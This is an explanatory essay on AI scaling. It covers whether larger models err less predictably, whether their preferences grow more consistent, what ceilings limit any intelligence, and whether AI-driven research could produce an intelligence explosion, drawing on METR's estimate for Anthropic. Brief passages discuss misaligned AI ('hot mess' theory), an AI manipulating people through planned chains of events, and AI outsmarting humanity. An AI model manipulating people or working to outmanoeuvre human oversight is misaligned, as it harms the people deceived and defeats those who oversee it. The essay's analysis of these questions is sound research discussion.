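In the artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million weights to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They then had each model take 2,048 steps on its own from each of thousands of starting points. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that these models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

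A critic objected that the small models' bias came from a lack of skill, not from learning the wrong goal. This is a serious limitation, because the training examples contained only one objective, so the models had no wrong goal to learn. Sohl-Dickstein answered that trends measured in small systems often extend to large ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. Scaling laws show that trends in loss have extended well, but nobody has shown the same for this split between bias and variance.

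### Averaging out the mistakes

A developer can reduce variance by combining several answers. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same.

Suppose the squared bias is 0.05 and the variance is 0.15, so error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to 0.015, which lowers the total error from 0.20 to 0.065 and error-incoherence to 23%. The remaining error is mostly bias, which further averaging can't remove.

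Once an agent has deleted a file or sent a payment, it can't average that action with nine alternatives. Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to help in a similar way. Agents already use one kind when they test their own code and fix what fails.

### Do preferences become more consistent?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that models become more coherent as they grow, but they measured preferences instead of errors. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and counted the choices. They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how highly the model seemed to value it, and fitted

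P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

The left side is the chance that the model picks x over y. For each outcome, μ is the average utility and σ is how much the utility varies from one choice to another. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns the difference into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both have a σ of 0.5, the model should pick x 92% of the time. When the formula fits well, a single ranking explains most of the model's choices.

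The fit improved with scale, and larger models produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in under 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When answering open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with their highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

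A model could produce a consistent ranking just by learning which outcomes people usually prefer, so the ranking doesn't have to come from the model's own values. *Utility Engineering* counts the open answers as evidence that the utilities guide decisions, but the utilities left a large share of choices unexplained.

Later work reproduced the consistency but cast doubt on what it means for behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted the same kind of ranking to seven newer models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The figure was 93.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, so the test may no longer separate small models from large ones very well. The paper is mainly about a gap between such preferences and what the models do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave more weight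 to a partner's payoff and the environment when asked directly than when playing strategic games.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar devised a harder test in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). If a model prefers a quiet park to a free concert, it should normally prefer a better park to the same concert at least as strongly. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison only if its chance of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome got better.

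| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

The middle-sized model did best in both conditions, so coherence didn't rise steadily with size. Reasoning helped all three models, and the smallest one with reasoning beat the largest without it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may make small models more coherent than the large models they learn from, but they haven't tested this.

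The pass mark is so strict that if each of the six steps from worst to best had an independent 5% chance of a small dip, only 74% of comparisons would pass. Mini's score with reasoning could therefore reflect occasional reversals in a mostly sensible ranking. The strictness doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 did worse than Mini, but three models from one family are too few to establish a general trend.

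Consistency can also depend on whose preferences a model is asked about. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things and found that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the answers. This tests how a model judges someone else's preferences, so a model could fail and still have consistent preferences of its own.

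### Can others exploit an inconsistent agent?

The money pump, a classic argument in decision theory, gives a reason to expect capable agents to become more coherent. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each exchange it likes. It starts with A, pays to swap it for C, pays again to swap C for B, and pays a third time to get A back. It has lost $3 and gained nothing, and a trader can repeat the process until the agent runs out of money. If training or competition penalises such losses, it should remove the preferences that cause them.

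The argument works only if somebody offers the trades and the agent keeps accepting them. A clever agent could notice the pattern and stop without making its preferences consistent. Becoming fully consistent also takes effort, and an agent may do better to tolerate small losses and spend that effort on its work.

The argument is weaker still against an agent that has no preference between some options. Suppose it can't rank a holiday against a bicycle, but prefers a holiday plus $10 to the holiday alone. It might swap the holiday and $10 for the bicycle, then swap the bicycle for the holiday alone, and end up $10 worse off. It can avoid such losses without ranking everything on a single scale if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already given up.

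Consistency is also hard to define. The agent that went round in a circle looks irrational if it cares only about what it owns, but consistent if it enjoys trading. An observer with enough freedom to define outcomes can describe almost any behaviour as maximising something. The money pump therefore predicts very little until somebody specifies what the agent cares about. At most, it gives a reason to expect training to remove inconsistencies that hurt performance, but it doesn't predict how quickly.

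### Different kinds of coherence

These works all use the word "coherent", but they measure different things.

| Work | What counts as coherent | Change with greater size or ability |
|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein's survey | Behaviour seems to serve one consistent set of goals | Falls, in raters' opinion |
| Hägele and colleagues | Mistakes are the same each time | Depends on the task |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Choices fit a single ranking | Rises |
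| Ajayi and colleagues | Improving an option never makes it less popular | No steady rise in one family |

A chess player can have consistent preferences, always favouring a win over a draw and a draw over a loss, yet blunder differently in every game. Conversely, the broken model that always answers "A" has no error-incoherence, but it would appear indifferent between all outcomes because Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders. So preferences can become more consistent with scale while errors become less so, and evidence for one trend doesn't refute the other.

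Agents that finish longer tasks need another kind of coherence: the ability to keep to a plan over many steps. Critics argued that developers already select for this, because a model that strays from its plan is less useful and sells less well. Sohl-Dickstein replied that developers try to reduce errors overall and don't specifically target the split between bias and variance. Both can be right, since a model can complete longer tasks than its predecessor and still fail less predictably.

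### A limit on ability, or a different way of failing?

Sohl-Dickstein wrote in 2023 that an agent might become less coherent and more effective at the same time. He treats effectiveness as roughly the agent's capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 80% to 40%, effectiveness rises from 8 to 40.

A comment on Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reconstructs his case for worrying less about powerful AI as assuming that an agent can harm another only if it plans more coherently. But people have driven many simpler species to extinction, even though his own raters tended to rank cleverer creatures as less coherent.

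Inconsistent errors are often easier for users to deal with than consistent ones. If a model fails a verifiable task at random half the time, five independent attempts will include a success 97% of the time. If it fails the same way every time, more attempts won't help. High error-incoherence on such tasks therefore means that performance could still rise with more test-time compute instead of plateauing.

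Variance could still slow progress if it falls more slowly than bias. Suppose a model starts with a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.2, and each hundredfold increase in size cuts the squared bias tenfold but the variance only 2.5-fold. After two such increases, error-incoherence has risen from 33% to 89%. The first increase cuts the total error fivefold, from 0.60 to 0.12, and the second cuts it about 3.3-fold, to 0.036. The second increase helps less, but in this example the error would keep falling towards zero as the model grew. Incoherence would set a ceiling only if variance stopped falling however large the model got and error correction couldn't reduce it either. Performance would degrade only if the total error rose. In the Qwen3 experiments, larger models made fewer errors even on the hardest questions.

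## Is there a ceiling on what any intelligence can achieve?

Even a system that made no avoidable mistakes would face limits. Some limits are set by the task, so that nobody can beat a tic-tac-toe player who always moves correctly. Other limits depend on the mind attempting the task. Hardly anyone can multiply two 20-digit numbers in their head, but a computer does it instantly. Only limits set by the task apply to every intelligence, and when people fail at something, it is often unclear which kind of limit stopped them.

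### Games with a best possible move

Chess is a finite game, so with perfect play on both sides it must be a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. This puts a ceiling on how well any intelligence can play. *The future of chess* points out that nobody has worked out which result perfect play gives, so the height of that ceiling is unknown.

Chess programs look ahead through possible moves, and each position they examine is called a node. Players' strength is given on the Elo scale, where a lead of d points predicts an average score of

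1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a draw counting as half a point. The table shows how much a program gains when it examines twice as many nodes per move.

| Program | Nodes per move | Gain from doubling | Average score against its weaker self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 100 to 200 | 40 points | 56% |
| Stockfish | 3,125 to 6,250 | 286 points | 84% |
| Stockfish 13 | 4 million to 64 million | about 25 points per doubling | 54% |
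| Leela | above 400,000 | 1 to 7 points | 50% to 51% |

The first two rows come from Blass's forum post *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, which reports matches of 8,000 games each. The third is calculated from *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which covers more than 110,000 games. At high node counts, Stockfish 13 played as well as a version without its neural network that examined 16 times as many nodes. At 64 million nodes, the network added about 100 points. Sixteen times as many nodes is four doublings, so each doubling added about 25 points. The last row is from Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, and its node counts aren't comparable with Stockfish's, because Leela does far more work on each node.

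Returns to search therefore rise at first and then shrink, but more search still helps. Part of the flattening comes from the way Elo measures strength, because good players make few mistakes and so draw more often. According to The Spectator (2022), 75% of games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with under 25% in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, and the share of games with a winner is lower still between computers. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult programs, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) records 55 draws and no wins up to late November. By contrast, Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses (*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*).

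If a program can draw 98% of its games against any opponent and loses the other 2%, even a perfect player will score only 51% against it, a lead of 7 Elo points. A tiny gain in Elo may therefore mean a program is close to perfect in ordinary games, but it doesn't show that the program would play perfectly from an unusual position.

The ceiling in chess is far above the level people have reached in centuries of study. Stockfish 13 beats a program rated about as high as the best human players while searching fewer than 100,000 nodes per move, which takes a modern PC a fraction of a second.

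### What the input can settle

A game of chess shows both players everything they need. Other tasks don't. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for any task in which a model produces an answer from an input:

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y).

X is the input and Y is the answer the user wants. H(Y), the entropy of Y, measures how uncertain the answer is before the model receives the input. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits and eight have 3. I(X;Y), the mutual information, measures how much of this uncertainty the input removes on average. R* is therefore the share of the uncertainty that the input can remove. The remaining uncertainty is the irreducible loss in the scaling laws.

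The proof uses the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. A model turns X into an internal representation and then turns that into an answer. Either step may lose information about Y, but neither can add any. A larger model may lose less, but it still has only X to work from.

A café offers four drinks, each with cake or a biscuit, and all eight orders are equally likely. Two of the drinks are hot, and the customer asks for "something hot".

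| What the model knows | Uncertainty removed | R* | Chance of guessing the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | 1 of 3 bits | 33% | 25% |
| The request, and that this customer always drinks tea | 2 of 3 bits | 67% | 50% |

The third bit is the choice between cake and a biscuit, and this customer has no settled preference. Majumdar splits the gap below 100% accordingly:

1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ.

The resolvable gap, δᵣ, comes from information that exists but is missing from the input, such as the customer's usual drink. The subjective gap, δᵤ, comes from questions with no fixed answer. In the café example, each gap is one third. Extra context can raise the ceiling by at most δᵣ, so the subjective gap remains. A formal proof has neither gap, a factual question may have only the resolvable gap, and creative writing has a subjective gap.

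R* measures the share of uncertainty an input removes, not the success rate. If an input narrows 1,024 equally likely answers to two, it removes 9 of 10 bits, so R* is 90%, but the best guess is right only half the time.

The bound also concerns matching one particular answer, which is often the wrong standard. Many different programs can do the same job, so Majumdar treats all that pass the tests as one answer, which brings R* for a fully specified program to 100%. Likewise, if the customer in the café would be equally happy with cake or a biscuit, either is a success. A subjective gap limits how well a model can guess the poem a reader has in mind, but not how good a poem it can write.

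As evidence, Majumdar compares different kinds of benchmarks. On most of the writing benchmarks, the top five models score almost the same, well below the maximum. On nearly all the mathematics benchmarks where the top scores are that close together, they are near 100%. This fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because models of the same generation may share a weakness that later ones will overcome. Majumdar acknowledges that R* can't be observed directly.

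An agent that can ask questions, search or run experiments can get information that its first input lacks. Suppose it has to identify one item in a million by asking yes-or-no questions. Asking about one item at a time takes about 500,000 questions on average, while halving the possibilities with each question takes 20. R* for the original input is the same in both cases, but the more intelligent agent gets past it much sooner. An agent can sometimes shrink the subjective gap too, since a customer who sees the cake may form a preference.

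### Forecasts that fail after a few days

Some information is out of reach even for an agent that looks for it. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, argues that this limits what any mind can predict, however intelligent. Its main example is the weather. For forecasts more than about ten days ahead, detailed simulations do worse than a guess based on the usual local climate.

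If an initial error ε grows at rate λ, a forecast stays within an acceptable error Δ for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε).

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, one more day of useful forecast requires initial measurements 1.4 times as accurate. Ten more days require 32 times the accuracy, and 30 more days require about 33,000 times. Extending real forecasts is probably harder, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems.

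AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has become as large as the bumper. A player who knows the ball's position to within a millimetre can predict about two bounces. Knowing it to within the width of an atom, which is ten million times more precise, adds only ten more. Quantum uncertainty prevents perfect measurement, so there is a limit to how many bounces any intelligence can predict.

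Chaos puts a ceiling on prediction, but prediction isn't always necessary. People build roofs without being able to forecast next month's storms. A reply to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* points out that a good player keeps the ball away from the areas where it bounces unpredictably. A player who can correct the ball's path after every bounce needs to predict only one bounce at a time. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its exact path is not, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed.

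Chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which could make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories in which an AI says one sentence and sets off a long chain of events exactly as planned. Such a plan would probably fail. But con artists don't need long-range forecasts, because they watch how the victim reacts and adjust. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts the limits on prediction but argues that they wouldn't stop an AI from outsmarting humanity.

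### Problems that take too long to solve exactly

Even with perfect information, a problem may take too much calculation to solve. A salesman who has to visit 20 cities, starting and ending at one of them, can choose between about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. Clever methods avoid checking them all, but for the hardest cases of many problems like this, every known exact method takes exponentially longer as the problem grows. If each extra city doubled the time, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more cities in the same time. Nobody has proved that much faster methods don't exist, though most computer scientists doubt that they do.

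An approximate answer is often good enough. When distances obey ordinary geometry, a method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 quickly finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, and other methods usually do much better. A delivery company loses little if its route is 1% too long. Approximation doesn't help someone trying to break a code, because a key that is nearly right is useless. Computational hardness therefore stops a superintelligence from doing some things, such as guessing a long random key, but doesn't stop it from planning much better than people.

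A more sweeping argument is based on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning software Keras, cited it in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* to argue that general intelligence doesn't exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

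The theorem's average includes every possible world, and in most of these the past tells you nothing about the future. Yudkowsky compares ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One method always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession instead gives heads a chance of

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

after M heads and N tails. With 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 67%. Laplace's rule soon does nearly as well as the fixed method on the 73% coin, and much better on most others. A person can also spot that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule never will. In a world with regularities, some methods are clearly more general than others, and the theorem puts no limit on how far this can go.

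### When thinking is not the bottleneck

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics to ask how much a task benefits from more intelligence when other factors limit it. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from cleverer scientists. He lists five limiting factors: the speed of the outside world, missing data, complexity such as chaos, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

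Suppose a ten-year medical project consists of six years of thinking and four years of waiting for experiments.

| Speed of thinking | Duration with the same experiments | Duration with half the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 years | 8 years |
| 10 times faster | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 100 times faster | 4.1 years | 2.1 years |
| Instant | 4 years | 2 years |

Speeding up the thinking from 10 to 100 times saves about six months, while choosing experiments well enough to need only half of them saves two years. Intelligence therefore has steeply diminishing returns if it only speeds up the thinking, but it can also reduce the minimum time needed by changing the plan. Amodei expects it to do this more and more. A clever enough system might replace slow animal experiments with tests on cells, or help redesign clinical trials. He thinks only some limits, such as physical laws, are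 absolute.

He estimates that more and better researchers could make major biological discoveries at least ten times more often. One of his examples is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists had known about the underlying bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This suggests that insight was scarcer than data. But CRISPR is a famous success chosen in hindsight, so it doesn't show how many equally promising ideas would have failed after years of work.

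Chollet is more pessimistic. He argues that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation, with its books, tools and institutions, so a better brain on its own would achieve little. He says that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over the world. He adds that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. He also claims that science advances at a steady rate even though more effort goes into it.

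MIRI replies that differences between people are a poor guide to larger differences in intelligence. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than other people's, nor 10,000 times faster. The smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that humans would never reach the Moon. Accumulated human knowledge isn't always decisive. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with no human games and surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. Adding more people can also be a poor substitute for one better mind. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online.

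The Go example is good evidence that accumulated human knowledge can fall far short of what is possible. It is weaker evidence about medicine, because Go has exact rules and a program can quickly play millions of games against itself, but it can't test whether a drug is safe that way.

Yudkowsky guesses that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up their field 50-fold, while making computers 1,000 times faster would speed it up at most fivefold. If research were a fixed sequence of thinking and computing, a 50-fold gain from faster thinking would mean that computing took up no more than 2% of the time, so faster computers would hardly help. Both guesses can be roughly right only if researchers change how they work when one input becomes plentiful, as Yudkowsky expects, for instance by running smaller experiments and thinking harder about them. The returns on intelligence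 probably depend more on how far researchers can adapt in this way than on how bottlenecked research looks today.

### What holds brains back

Energy, space and signal speed limit brains whatever the task. A human brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and for most of human history people had to find the food to power it. Its wiring also takes up space. If every nerve cell were connected to every other, doubling the number of cells would roughly quadruple the number of connections, so in larger brains each cell can connect directly to only a smaller share of the others. Nerve fibres carry signals at only about 1 to 100 metres a second, and the faster fibres are generally thicker, which leaves less room for others.

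Chollet suggested that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky answers that the same argument would show that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. A larger brain uses more energy and makes birth more dangerous, so evolution should stop enlarging it once further growth does more harm than good. The human brain kept growing over the last few million years, which Yudkowsky also takes as a sign that the benefit of each increase in size was rising, perhaps because the brain's organisation was improving. But the drawbacks may have shrunk instead, for example because of better food, so the fossil record doesn't settle the matter.

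Machines face different constraints from brains. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains, and its size isn't limited by the width of a birth canal. A nerve signal travelling at 10 metres a second takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in an optical fibre covers about 3,000 kilometres in that time, so a machine the size of a continent could pass signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

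Signal delays limit machines too, because their effect depends on how long they are compared with each calculation. A chip running at two billion cycles a second finishes a cycle in the time light takes to travel 15 centimetres. Parts of a large machine therefore spend many cycles waiting for data from each other, which is why communication between chips was one of the limits in Epoch AI's forecast for 2030. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, as Amodei notes. These limits differ from the ones that shaped the brain, and there is no reason for them to fall at the same level of ability.

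### How much room is there above people?

A limit on how well a task can be done applies to people as well as machines, so it restricts a machine's lead only where people are already close to the limit. Heninger and Johnson explain that this can happen when a task is so easy that people do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nobody can do it well, like forecasting the weather a month ahead. Chess and Go fall between these extremes, and people turned out to be far below the best possible play in both. Science, engineering and persuasion have no known ceiling near human level, though nobody has a way to calculate where their ceilings would be.

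It would also be a strange coincidence if the limit of intelligence were at the human level. Human brains evolved under tight limits on energy and size, and in evolutionary terms, people built a technological civilisation soon after they became able to. That suggests human intelligence is nearer the minimum needed to build one than the maximum possible. This argument is about what could exist, and doesn't show that today's methods can build it. One commenter on *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest people for five to ten years, without explaining why it would stop there.

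Machines could outperform humanity even if none of their individual judgements were better than the best person's. A comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes a hypothetical AI equivalent to 10 trillion very capable people, each working at 100 times normal speed. It couldn't forecast next month's weather, but in a day it could finish work that would take the present population centuries, provided the work didn't have to wait for experiments.

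Even under a low ceiling, small advantages may add up to a decisive lead. Suppose people predict a market's direction correctly 50% of the time, and no intelligence could do better than 51%. On a single even-money bet, the difference barely matters. Over 10,000 independent bets of the same size, the better forecaster has about a 98% chance of making a profit.

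## Would AI that improves AI keep progress going?

If chips, data or money ran short, progress would depend more on research, and AI systems already do part of that research. Each improvement to AI might then bring the next one sooner. Supporters expect progress to accelerate and take AI far beyond human ability. Critics expect each improvement to be harder to find than the last, so that the growing difficulty soon offsets the extra help from AI.

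### The case for an explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines would design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

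The philosopher David Chalmers set out this argument in three steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). People will build AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI will lead to more intelligent AI, and this will lead to far more intelligent AI, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. The last step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

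If every generation of AI is 10% better than the one before, the tenth is 2.6 times as good as the original and the fiftieth 117 times. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is only half the previous one, AI levels off about 21% above where it started. AI improves AI in both cases, so a feedback loop alone doesn't show that progress will take off.

Chalmers suggested that small differences in ability may have disproportionately large effects. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person of his day would have designed nothing important. But comparing two people provides little evidence about how much the tenth generation of machines would improve on the ninth.

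### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, also a philosopher, disputes the assumption that growth would be sustained. He thinks this assumption needs strong evidence because growth rarely keeps accelerating for long, and he gives several reasons to expect that it would not be sustained.

Good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad cites economists' finding that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This is evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that a feedback loop would fail. The number of transistors doubled about 20 times over that period, while the number of researchers doubled just over four times. That is nearly five doublings of transistors for each doubling of researchers. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of researchers, there would have been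 far more researchers than Moore's law required.

Bottlenecks are another reason, since even with cleverer software, progress may be delayed by the need for experiments or new chips. How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another.

Thorstad also points to physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the supply of energy. These limits rule out endless growth but would still allow a few years of very fast growth.

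His last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. This matches the logarithmic returns found throughout scaling research. But if each doubling of computing power or software efficiency brings the same gain, progress accelerates when the doublings come faster and faster. The dispute is therefore about how quickly the doublings would come.

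### How the returns decide the outcome

In economists' models of this loop, the outcome depends on a single parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency doubles when developers need half as much compute for the same performance.

Assume that AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and work done in parallel is as useful as work done in sequence. After one doubling of efficiency, the same chips can do twice as much research. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is therefore

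2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If the first doubling takes six months, the results are as follows.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.5 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.8 months | 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1 year | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 years | about 510 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1, but it never stops at any of these values. A value below 1 therefore means diminishing returns but not a ceiling. With r = 0.5, someone watching for only a few years could easily mistake the slowdown for a plateau.

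At r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 20.5 months, which is impossible. r must eventually fall as software approaches the best that the hardware allows, so even an explosion would end in a plateau, though perhaps a very high one.

The threshold also rises if workers get in each other's way. If twice as many AI workers get only 1.5 times as much research done, r has to exceed about 1.7 before progress accelerates.

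### What is r?

A common way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. The earlier estimates put efficiency growth at 1.5-fold to 5.3-fold a year, or 0.6 to 2.4 doublings. r would then be between 0.6 and 2.4 if research inputs doubled every year, and between 0.3 and 1.2 if they quadrupled. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, gives a similarly wide range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2.

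Research inputs are as hard to measure as the results. An analyst has to decide how much weight to give a brilliant researcher relative to an average one, and how to combine researchers and the compute they use for experiments into a single measure. Past returns to research may also predict future ones poorly if AI systems are good at different kinds of research than people are.

Past estimates of r attribute the whole benefit of the algorithms described earlier to research, but part of it came from larger training runs, because these algorithms help more at larger scale. If AI improved itself on a fixed number of chips, that part would be missing, so r would be lower than estimated.

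In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the bias is probably small and illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, it could use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, a 2.5-fold gain.

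The correction is small because only a year passed between the two models. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows only 1.5-fold in three months, so the bias would be even smaller for a company that measures its progress every few months. Estimates that span a decade, like those of Gundlach and colleagues, are much more susceptible to it.

But a small correction can still matter. The gain in Davidson's example falls by about a quarter when counted in doublings. That would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9 and turn slowly accelerating progress into slowly decelerating progress. Davidson is also guessing at how companies measure their gains, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

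### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop of AI improving AI has begun to work comes from METR's report of 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. Zvi, who quotes the report at length, says the material included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, records of algorithmic efficiency and staff surveys.

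METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

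The result depends on the calculation method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers it possible that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look too large. The index also shares its public counterpart's weakness of mostly covering tasks that are easy to check.

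Some of the acceleration shows up only in models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times in figures published with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that including newer unreleased models raised METR's estimate above 1.7.

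METR also looked for shortages in algorithms, data, and compute for both training and experiments that might stop further progress in the next 12 months. It found no evidence of a serious shortage, but it isn't confident in that finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

Outsiders can't check most of this because of the redactions mentioned earlier, which could cover any non-public information. METR also says that much of the missing evidence could be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to fit it together. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive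 and could show other companies how to go faster.

METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free in the work and depends on companies for future access. However, it openly criticised the redactions, which is some evidence of independence. The doubling is therefore a credible estimate for one company's test scores over one year, and weaker evidence about anything else.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

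METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without AI's help would still be about 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, but the details are redacted.

It is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. That removes the most obvious alternative explanation, but it leaves out the compute researchers use for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the argument is that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which

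speed of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes the work of both people and AI. If AI makes labour ten times as productive and research compute stays the same, progress is 3.5 times as fast. If research compute also grows tenfold, progress is ten times as fast, but labour accounts for only 55% of the doublings in speed. After allowing for growth in research compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

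AI may also have caused the extra spending on compute, by making the experiments worth running. But that doesn't support the case for an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips, because in that scenario the company couldn't buy more.

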